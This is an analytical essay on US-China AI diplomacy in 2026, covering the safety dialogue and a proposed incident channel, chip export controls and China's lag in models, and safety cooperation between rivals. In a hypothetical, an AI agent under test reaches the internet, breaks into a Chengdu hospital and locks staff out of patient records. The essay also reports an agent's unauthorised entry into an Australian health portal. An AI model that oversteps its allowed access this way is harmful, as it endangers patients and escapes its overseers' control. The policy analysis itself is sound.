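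Bessent later suggested that the dialogue cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and how to keep cyber and biological weapons from non-state groups. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports both his suggestions and the view of Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, who welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Guo called the talks the "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, the name China had used for those in Geneva.

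### Shenzhen and the unwritten understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump. Xi brought Wang Yi, He Lifeng, his chief of staff Cai Qi and the Guangdong party leader Huang Kunming, according to the Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026). In this account, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks so that AI always stays under human control, and Trump named super intelligence, farm goods and energy as areas for more cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", their new term for the relationship. The account does not mention military decisions.

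The military understanding comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. VOA later reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, so it rests on the account of one participant, who had an interest in showing that the trip had achieved something. He may have reported the agreement accurately, or he may have turned Xi's general remarks about human control into something more specific.

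Bessent's own wording also varied. In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A rule about "any" military decision might forbid a warship's automatic gun from shooting down an incoming missile before a sailor has time to approve the shot, but a rule about "major" operations would not. Bessent did not specify in either version whether the person must make the decision or may simply approve what a machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who supports the idea, told VOA that without clear limits commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine. A promise without an agreed text would also be very hard to check.

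Trump also said the same day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but gave no content, timetable or method, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, said that America seemed to want both countries to manage the risks while it kept its own technological lead.

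Under the September texts, another exchange on AI was due that month. Bessent had expected it to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, which arguably met this commitment, but reports of the summit describe no separate session for technical experts. Trade talks moved faster. The Board of Trade that Trump and Xi created this year held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and its agricultural working group was due to meet soon afterwards, according to The Straits Times.

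### Experts without authority

The Asia Society analysis, written after the Beijing summit, offers one reason why an agreement between presidents to talk can produce little. It argues that both governments have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people with the expertise to judge frontier models are not the people with power.

Most of the US government's expertise in testing AI models is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. Five leading companies voluntarily let CAISI examine their models, but it cannot delay a release. It also has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

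Other agencies have more power but do not fit the job well. The National Security Agency has AI experts, but China would hardly treat a spy agency as a neutral technical partner. The Office of the National Cyber Director concentrates on defending networks. Since 2024, the Energy Department has run classified tests of whether Anthropic's models help people build nuclear weapons, but this work, though valuable, is narrow.

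Bessent runs the talks because he runs the trade negotiations. His staff is small, and the Treasury has little experience with AI. The office with the most useful experts is in Howard Lutnick's department, and Bessent quarrelled publicly with that department a week before Shenzhen.

China divides the work in a similar way. The foreign ministry represents the country abroad but has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct the agencies that oversee AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, must approve generative AI services before the public can use them, but it focuses largely on controlling information. Other ministries and the army have their own responsibilities. The closest counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. The association does not test models itself, but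 several of its members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on America's export blacklist, which would make its participation awkward.

The analysis suggests that Cai Qi could become important because he is close to Xi and sits on the party commission that oversees the internet regulator. He attended the Shenzhen meeting, but as chief of staff he attends many such meetings, so his presence shows little about Beijing's plans for AI.

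The Asia Society argues that the Geneva channel lapsed mainly because generalist diplomats staffed it. This is only partly convincing, as Sullivan's account suggests a simpler reason, that Trump's team did not want the channel. A frightening new AI model was also enough to revive the talks in 2026, without new institutions. The argument fits the following months better. After September, both presidents publicly supported the channel, but neither government had said who would answer it. The Asia Society expected this stage to take at least one to two years, so the delay alone does not show bad faith.

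### One incident, step by step

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on hacking problems, and the agent reaches the open internet, breaks into a Chengdu hospital's network, copies some files and, a day later, locks staff out of patient records. The two governments still have to decide how they would handle such a case.

#### Reporting at home

The hospital would probably notice first. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give network operators a few hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents, so the Chinese government could know about the attack on the day the records became unavailable. The American government might know nothing about it. A law California passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, which is far too slow for a crisis. A company can also report only what it has noticed,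 and OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had entered the Australian health portal.

Beijing would therefore probably make the first call, asking Washington, "Is this yours?" To answer, American officials would have to ask every large developer to search its records that night. They could do this quickly only if they already had the right contacts and the companies were required to respond.

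#### The threshold for a warning

Paul Triolo told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be one likely trigger for a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In the Chengdu case, a warning would be due when the agent first got in under Triolo's trigger, but not until a day later, after the damage, under Chan's.

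The incidents of 2026 show how much the choice matters. Had the Australian portal been Chinese, OpenAI's intrusion would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, since the agent saw only statistics and file names. A low threshold gives earlier warning but would produce many more calls, each requiring the caller to admit a security failure. Governments might ignore the calls or stop making them. Technical staff could instead exchange routine notices about break-ins, with urgent calls saved for cases of harm.

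Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents, because a government that had ordered an attack would not announce it. It could still help after an attack by criminals, if both governments want to say that criminals were responsible.

#### Who answers

Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, based in either the existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. CAISI's experts could understand a message about the Chengdu agent but could not order its developer to shut it down. The NSA could trace the attack, but Beijing would suspect the agency's motives. In China, the foreign ministry could take the call but would have to ask the internet regulator or the police what had happened at the hospital.

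Each government would therefore need a duty officer who can reach technical experts, the companies and a senior official within minutes. Sisson thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly important infrastructure, should reach both presidents quickly. An incident at a hospital probably would not need to, unless Chinese officials already suspected an attack.

#### What each side can say

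A useful first message could be short. The Americans could say when the agent started, which internet addresses it used, whether the company had stopped it, and that nobody had told it to attack the hospital. The Chinese could use the addresses to look for other victims. The Americans could share all of this without handing over the model or the instructions it was following.

Details of the flaw that the agent exploited are harder to share. The hospital needs them to repair its system, but the same flaw may exist in thousands of American systems, or an American spy agency may be using it. The Chinese have a similar problem, because a detailed account of how they spotted the agent would show how well they monitor their networks. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects such information. The two sides could partly settle this in advance, for instance by agreeing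 to share, within hours, instructions for blocking an agent, but to share details of the flaw only after the maker of the affected system has repaired it.

The channel would help less if the agent ran on an open-weight model on a private server in a third country, because the developer would have no records to search. Both governments could only say that they did not know, which would offer little reassurance.

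### When other disputes interrupt the talks

The ambitious case for engagement holds that the AI talks can steady the whole US-China relationship. To do that, the talks must do more than continue through a serious dispute about something else. They must also make that dispute less dangerous.

China's record is discouraging on whether talks survive a crisis. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between military commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on drugs, crime and the return of illegal migrants. The meetings on safety at sea were the two countries' closest equivalent to the yearly reviews that the American and Soviet navies kept up through the last years of the Cold War.

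Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restore military contacts. Earlier that month, American and Chinese officials held rare talks on nuclear arms control. China suspended the nuclear talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

This is a form of linkage. When China breaks off talks that both countries need, it shows anger without giving up much and puts pressure on Washington over Taiwan. The United States sometimes does something similar, as when it postponed its secretary of state's trip to Beijing in February 2023 because of the Chinese balloon. But China's habit matters more for AI, because it has stopped the kind of talks meant to prevent accidents.

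In a speech in Shenzhen, Xi praised cooperation on drugs, telephone and online fraud, and the return of migrants, then called for coordination on AI. He also told the United States to keep "doing the right thing" on Taiwan. China had suspended cooperation on drugs, migrants and crime in 2022. Grouping AI with these issues suggests that Beijing sees it as another useful area of cooperation, and so one it could withdraw from.

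Biden and Xi issued their nuclear statement in Lima four months after China had suspended arms control talks, which is evidence that the two governments can reach some agreements even when those talks have stopped. The statement was short, needed no staff and committed neither military to new meetings. The incident channel will be harder to keep open because it depends on people on both sides continuing to answer.

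### The test of November 2026

The best recent evidence that talks steadied relations comes from the week of the Shenzhen summit. The American rule on remote access to chips came out on 16 November, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it. Beijing threatened countermeasures but announced none before the summit, and then still talked about AI safety. Washington had shown similar patience in September. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that members of both parties were pressing Trump to confront Xi over reports that China had given Iran intelligence for attacks on American troops, but the summit still went ahead.

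The talks survived, but it is much less clear that they caused Beijing's restraint. Comparing four occasions when Washington tightened its technology controls helps to distinguish between possible explanations for it.

| American step | Official AI contacts | Trade truce | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first advanced chip controls | None | No | Protests; Xi met Biden five weeks later |
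| December 2024: controls on memory and chipmaking tools | Lima statement, 16 days earlier | No | Ban on some mineral exports the next day |
| September 2025: blacklist extended to affiliates | None under way | Yes | Sweeping rare-earth controls ten days later |
| November 2026: remote-access rule | Dialogue and planned channel | Yes | Threats, then a friendly summit |

The December 2024 case counts most directly against the ambitious claim. The two presidents had just reached their most important understanding on AI, yet China retaliated over chips as soon as the new controls appeared. Biden had only seven weeks left in office, though, so Beijing had little to gain by holding back. The 2025 case shows that a trade truce was not enough to prevent retaliation either. In 2022 Beijing showed restraint without a truce or AI talks, perhaps because it had not yet built its system of mineral licences.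 Four cases under different presidents cannot prove much, but they show no sign that AI talks make China less likely to retaliate.

Analysts mostly attribute the calm of November 2026 to causes other than talks about AI. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions within the administration and wanted to protect its relationship with Trump, whom she calls "Xi's best option". New mineral controls would have wrecked the trade truce. William Yang of the International Crisis Group thinks both presidents were strengthening their personal ties before a more hostile Congress meets in January. On these accounts, both countries would probably have stayed calm even if they had not discussed AI.

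A less flattering explanation is that delay suits China. Kuo Yu-jen, a scholar in Taiwan, told Reuters that the summits achieved Xi's goal, which was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that by 21 November, after three meetings, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. China had also delivered only a fraction of the non-soybean farm purchases it had promised, and had not freed two Americans whom Washington considers wrongfully detained. If cooperation on AI were spreading goodwill to other disputes, we might expect progress on some of these.

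The November quarrel was also about chips, while the 2022 and 2024 suspensions were about Taiwan. According to the Chinese account, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. This avoided the kind of dispute most likely to end the AI talks.

### What would settle the question

A serious clash over Taiwan would be the clearest test of whether the talks can last. If Washington announced a large arms sale to Taiwan and Beijing suspended military meetings but continued the AI talks between experts and kept the incident channel staffed, the two governments would have kept AI separate from their other disputes, which they never managed with arms control. If Beijing cancelled the AI talks as well, those who expect them to steady the relationship would have to explain why they should do better than talks on climate or safety at sea.

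If the truce lapsed on 10 January and the experts kept meeting, this would weaken the explanation based on trade and suggest that both governments valued the AI talks for their own sake. A change of president would test how much the talks depend on the relationship between Trump and Xi. The Geneva talks did not continue after the presidency changed in 2025.

Showing that AI talks calm other disputes would require more evidence, of a different kind. It would have to show that officials used contacts or habits from the AI talks to settle a dispute about something else, which historians may learn only from memoirs and archives. Until then, it would help to have evidence that China retaliated less when AI cooperation was active than it did in otherwise similar crises when it was not.

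Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the truce expires. Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*, a Greek version of an Associated Press report, counts it as their fourth meeting since May. Vesti.ru's *Трамп* reported on 5 December that Trump had told Fox News that Xi was coming. Another pledge to cooperate on AI would add little unless it came with a date for the experts to meet or the names of the two offices that will answer the incident channel. Either would show that the two governments are putting the September promise into practice.

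## Whether technology restrictions keep China behind, and what they cost

Chinese AI models trailed American ones throughout 2026, by about three to eight months on most measures, and Chinese developers had far less compute. The chip controls probably explain much of the compute shortage. Supporters of decoupling also credit them for the lag in models, but that effect is harder to establish. Because of the wider restrictions, American companies have also lost sales, and scientists in both countries have lost some of their best partners.

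### How far behind Chinese models are

China's leading models are mostly open-weight and America's are mostly closed, so comparing open with closed models is roughly a comparison of the two countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model was released. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, which puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The comparison excludes unreleased models, so the gap between the laboratories could be longer.

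The US government's testing centre found a much longer lag in the spring. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI modelled the chance that a model solves a task as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. It fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests and converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 12 times the odds on any given task. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, V4 seemed only two months behind.

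Much of the difference comes from tests that developers cannot see in advance. V4 scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. But on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to famous tests, and the questions sometimes leak into training data. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 sets of tests, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

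Other measurements mostly fall within this range. Epoch AI, a research group, compares each country's best models on an index that combines many tests. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute compared leading Chinese models with older closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, compared how long a task open and closed models can complete.

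| Measurement | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days, or about 3 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because analysts define it differently. An American model rarely has exactly the same score as a Chinese one, so an analyst has to compare the Chinese model with the next American model above or below it, or fit smooth lines through both countries' results. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers fitting lines. Raschka uses the American model above, which tends to shorten the lag.

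It is also hard to tell whether the gap is closing. In September the best open model was three points behind the leader on another Artificial Analysis ranking, the Intelligence Index. By late November Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, but Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between. In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend on one index and projected that the gap would reach zero on that date. Raschka measured a gap of three months that day. Dborin's average over 18 tests was flat at just under five months.

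The lag is larger in hacking, where the military case for a lead is strongest. In July, British and American government testers had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. Even so, K3, which anyone can download, completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts.

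Chinese models come closest to American ones when ordinary users vote. On Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers, Anthropic had 1,503 points in March 2026 and Alibaba had 1,449, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A 54-point lead means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. The Stanford report concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", as Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) notes. But both countries' models can handle most everyday questions, so the votes are weak evidence of how the models compare on long or specialised work.

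### What a six-month lag means

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If Chinese models follow the same path L months later, American models can complete tasks 2^(L/3.6) times as long. With a six-month lag, the ratio is about 3.2, so when American models can complete 24-hour tasks, Chinese models can complete tasks of about seven and a half hours.

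| Lag | Ratio if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Ratio if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 2.2 |

In early 2025, METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling every seven months. Progress has since sped up, so China could stay exactly six months behind while the gap between what its models and American models can do grows.

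A company that needs an hour's work done can use either country's model and will often pick the cheaper one, so the ratio does not mean that Chinese models are worth a third as much. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, and the lag differs from skill to skill. The lag may also change over time. Mozilla calculated that the time horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5, which would close a 4.4-month gap in about 11 months. That forecast looks doubtful, because METR's newer estimate has the frontier doubling faster than either. Finally, a six-month lag does not show whether chip controls, money or talent caused it.

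### China's shortage of compute

China trails the United States by far more in compute than in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Huawei's output of compute is less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and could fall to around 1% by 2028 if China cannot buy foreign memory, because Nvidia's output is growing much faster. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

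Chinese chips are better suited to running finished AI models than to training new ones. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Nvidia's Rubin can do 25 times as many low-precision operations a second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT (50 quadrillion versus 2 quadrillion), but it moves data to and from memory only about five times as fast. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model. Training is harder because thousands of chips must work together for weeks without failing. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes China's domestic chips as prone to defects and scattered among many developers. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, only two of the notable models that China alone had developed by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips.

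Smugglers make up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a third of all China's compute. The estimate combines two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and gives about 530,000 after adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each sells, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate has a wide 90% range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.

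The think tank CNAS had estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates agree fairly well but are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. Customs records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

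The amount of compute China rents is even more uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies might be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced compute abroad and smuggle another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* concludes that any judgment about the controls is guesswork without a credible estimate of China's total compute.

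#### What Chinese developers say

Some of the strongest evidence that the shortage hurts comes from Chinese companies. *US-China chip export debate highlights risks for AI leadership* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a public debate in which DeepSeek's founder was quoted as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In November 2026, people familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that losing all access to overseas compute could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, and that capacity inside China could not make up the difference. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* adds that Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027. Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5.

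Such statements depend on the audience. A developer has reason to complain about chips if it wants Washington to ease its restrictions or Beijing to pay for more data centres, but not when it is talking to shareholders. In May 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough high-end chips to train a few more generations of models. The Moonshot and Z.ai accounts are more convincing than most because the sources spoke anonymously and gave dates that anyone can check. But they also put part of the blame on American safeguards against distillation, which tightened at about the same time.

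### Estimating what the controls did

Nobody can observe how China would have done if it had kept buying the best American chips. The simplest substitute is to compare China's lag behind the United States before and after each tightening of the controls. The lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but this does not show that the controls were ineffective. Chinese developers might have caught up completely without them. The lag may also have shrunk because China imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips before Washington blocked those too, and smuggled and rented more.

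Another approach is to compare the gap in compute with the gap between models. America has about seven times China's compute. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a sevenfold shortfall equals a little over two years of growth (2.5^2.15 ≈ 7.2). Yet Chinese models are only months behind. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found it surprising that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given the difference in compute. Chinese developers evidently make up most of the shortfall in other ways, such as published research, better methods, distillation and foreign data centres. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers.

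Suppose China would have had twice as much compute without the controls. This is plausible, because in late 2023 Nvidia got 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue from China and the other countries that the new rules covered. A doubling is worth about nine months of growth in the supply of chips, or roughly a third of China's shortfall. If China's lag in models shrank by the same proportion, the controls would account for one to three months of the three-to-eight-month lag. This crude estimate would be too low if the research gains from extra compute compound, and too high if Chinese companies would have used the extra chips for cheap consumer services.

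Dealers in China have sold smuggled chips for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that if they could legally get all the chips they wanted, so the controls are clearly restricting supply. The premium reflects how much companies want more chips, but it doesn't measure how much those chips would improve their models.

The most promising method is to compare Chinese developers that differ in how much they depend on foreign chips. Paul Triolo told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Moonshot and Alibaba rely most on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek and Z.ai have been adapting their work to Huawei's chips. The November rule should therefore slow Moonshot and Alibaba more. This comparison is better than comparing China with itself in a different year, but it will be imperfect because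 Z.ai also expects delays from the rule and all four companies face the new safeguards against distillation.

### What the restrictions cost

#### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

When Washington blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips it could no longer sell and expected to lose about $8 billion of revenue in the following quarter. Export controls have also hurt many other American companies. Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and colleagues (2024) studied suppliers whose Chinese customers had become subject to the controls. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% around the announcements, a combined loss of about $130 billion in market value, and their revenue, profits and borrowing fell afterwards. They also dropped Chinese customers whom the controls did not cover, and did not replace them with new ones elsewhere.

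Reopening the market has not brought the sales back. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the 750,000 or so H200s that Washington had cleared. Beijing is part of the reason. Chinese customs officials at first blocked the H200, according to reports that TIME cites. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) noted that by May Beijing had become less eager for relief from the controls as its push for self-sufficiency advanced.

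Huawei has gained the customers Nvidia lost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of compute in China, on paper and excluding smuggled chips. But IFP, the think tank behind the forecast on rented compute, argues that controls on chipmaking equipment, not lost American sales, determine how many chips China can make, and that Beijing would guarantee Huawei buyers whatever Nvidia did. Huawei's small output supports the first claim. The weak H200 orders support the second, though Beijing may have exaggerated its reluctance to buy to get better chips.

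#### Critical minerals

In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in direct retaliation for American chip controls, though Xi had called for this kind of leverage before those controls existed. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium. Economists at the US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cut American output by $3.4 billion a year, which is small for the whole economy but serious for the companies that need these metals. Chinese controls, like American ones, can be evaded. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American buyers had imported unusually large amounts of antimony through Thailand and Mexico in the first months of the ban.

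On 24 November 2026, three days before the ban was due to resume, Beijing extended its suspension to 10 January, when the rest of the trade truce expires. It kept the licensing system behind the ban, so it can cut off supplies again at short notice. According to a Bloomberg column in Mint, the economists Fabio Natalucci and Alessandro Rebucci compare the two countries' position to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. They expect it to hold back full decoupling but not repeated flare-ups. Epoch AI estimates, however, that a shock to the semiconductor supply would hurt China 2.7 times as much as the United States.

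#### Science and innovation

Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling*, use patents to measure how much Chinese and American inventors build on each other's work. By their measure, the two countries are decoupled when each country's patents mostly cite its own, and China is dependent when its patents cite American ones far more than the reverse. They find that the two countries grew steadily more integrated over the first two decades of the century. China's dependence on American technology rose in the first decade and fell in the second, so the fall began well before the chip controls, while the two countries were still becoming more integrated.

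An earlier version of their paper linked decoupling in a field to more Chinese patents in it, but also to lower productivity and market value among Chinese companies. This fits one side's expectation that Chinese engineers will invent replacements, and the other's that the replacements will cost more or work less well than the originals. The finding is a correlation, and it covers many industries in the years before the current controls on AI chips.

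For science, the best evidence comes from studies of government investigations into researchers. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) found that after the Justice Department began the China Initiative, Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans published lower-quality papers with less accomplished co-authors. The most productive researchers lost the most. American science also suffered. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) found that after the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began investigating scientists' foreign ties, American life scientists with past partners in China became less productive than those with partners in other countries.

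Policies on people caused these losses, not chip controls. The United States could block sales of H200 chips to China and still encourage joint papers on mathematics or medicine, and the studies suggest that such collaboration would benefit American science. Senator Hawley has proposed the opposite approach, a ban on joint AI research.

### Why both sides find support in the same facts

A supporter of the controls can argue that the shortage of compute is real and that leaks have hidden its effects. Smugglers supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025, foreign data centres supplied more, and distillation let developers copy abilities they had not developed themselves. When Washington and the American laboratories began to close these routes in the autumn of 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai expected delays almost immediately. On this account, China is only slightly behind because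 enforcement was poor, and its own chips cannot make up the shortage for years.

A sceptic can reply that four years of controls have produced a lag of a few months, and that Chinese developers kept up using a seventh of America's compute. In the debate Mitchell reported, Triolo argued that the controls had forced Chinese companies to work together and innovate. DW similarly describes how Chinese companies turned to open models built on "good enough" technology. Zvi Mowshowitz opposes selling chips to China, but his *On Kimi K3* notes that K3 fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The sceptic would add that, in return for this short delay, America gave Huawei a protected home market and Beijing a reason to use its minerals as a weapon.

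The sceptics are closer to right about the years up to mid-2026, when the controls cut China's compute sharply but seem to have slowed its models only a little. The supporters may be closer to right about what comes next, because the largest legal loophole closed only in November and the companies that used it expect to suffer. VOA reports that Kyle Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, but also expects China's AI industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

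Release dates in 2027 will provide the first real test. If Kimi K4 slips to the summer while DeepSeek keeps its pace on Huawei chips, foreign compute matters but China can replace it, and the benefit to America will be temporary. If both fall behind on non-public tests, the supporters' case becomes much stronger. If neither falls behind, the rule has failed or compute matters less than supporters think. Chan's benchmark is how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform, and Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

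The stage of training at which delays occur will also matter. Chan points out that safeguards against distillation mostly affect post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks, while a lack of compute mostly affects pretraining, which builds its basic abilities. Smaller or later pretraining runs would therefore suggest that the chip controls are causing the delays. The rule now also requires foreign data centres to get licences to keep serving large Chinese customers. Their applications may be the best source of new data, and should give Washington its first reliable count of how much compute China rents.

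## Whether rivals can cooperate on AI safety without being exploited

Americans who distrust joint work with China on AI safety mostly fear that it will make Chinese AI more capable, or that China will break its promises. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he did not know because China might not pause too. Chinese officials have similar fears about America. Governments can reduce the risk of helping a rival by choosing carefully what they share, but the risk of cheating depends on what each side can check.

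### Which safety research helps a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge joint research by four risks. It could make AI everywhere more capable. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers made chatbots safer but also more useful. Joint research could also help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets such as weak points in a power grid, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

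They apply these risks to four areas of research. The table condenses their reasoning.

| Area | Making AI more capable | Helping the rival more | Exposing secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Unlikely in most cases | Small if both sides already know what is being checked | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security | A hidden flaw could fake compliance |
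| Shared protocols and standards | Very small | Very small | Small if they avoid security details | No access to systems, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
| Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software | Possible, since the tools have many uses | Possible, but hard to hide | Depends on what it is built on | Misuse or tampering |
| Testing methods | Mostly indirect | Real for methods that draw out hidden abilities | Real for hacking and weapons | Joint tests may need special access to models |

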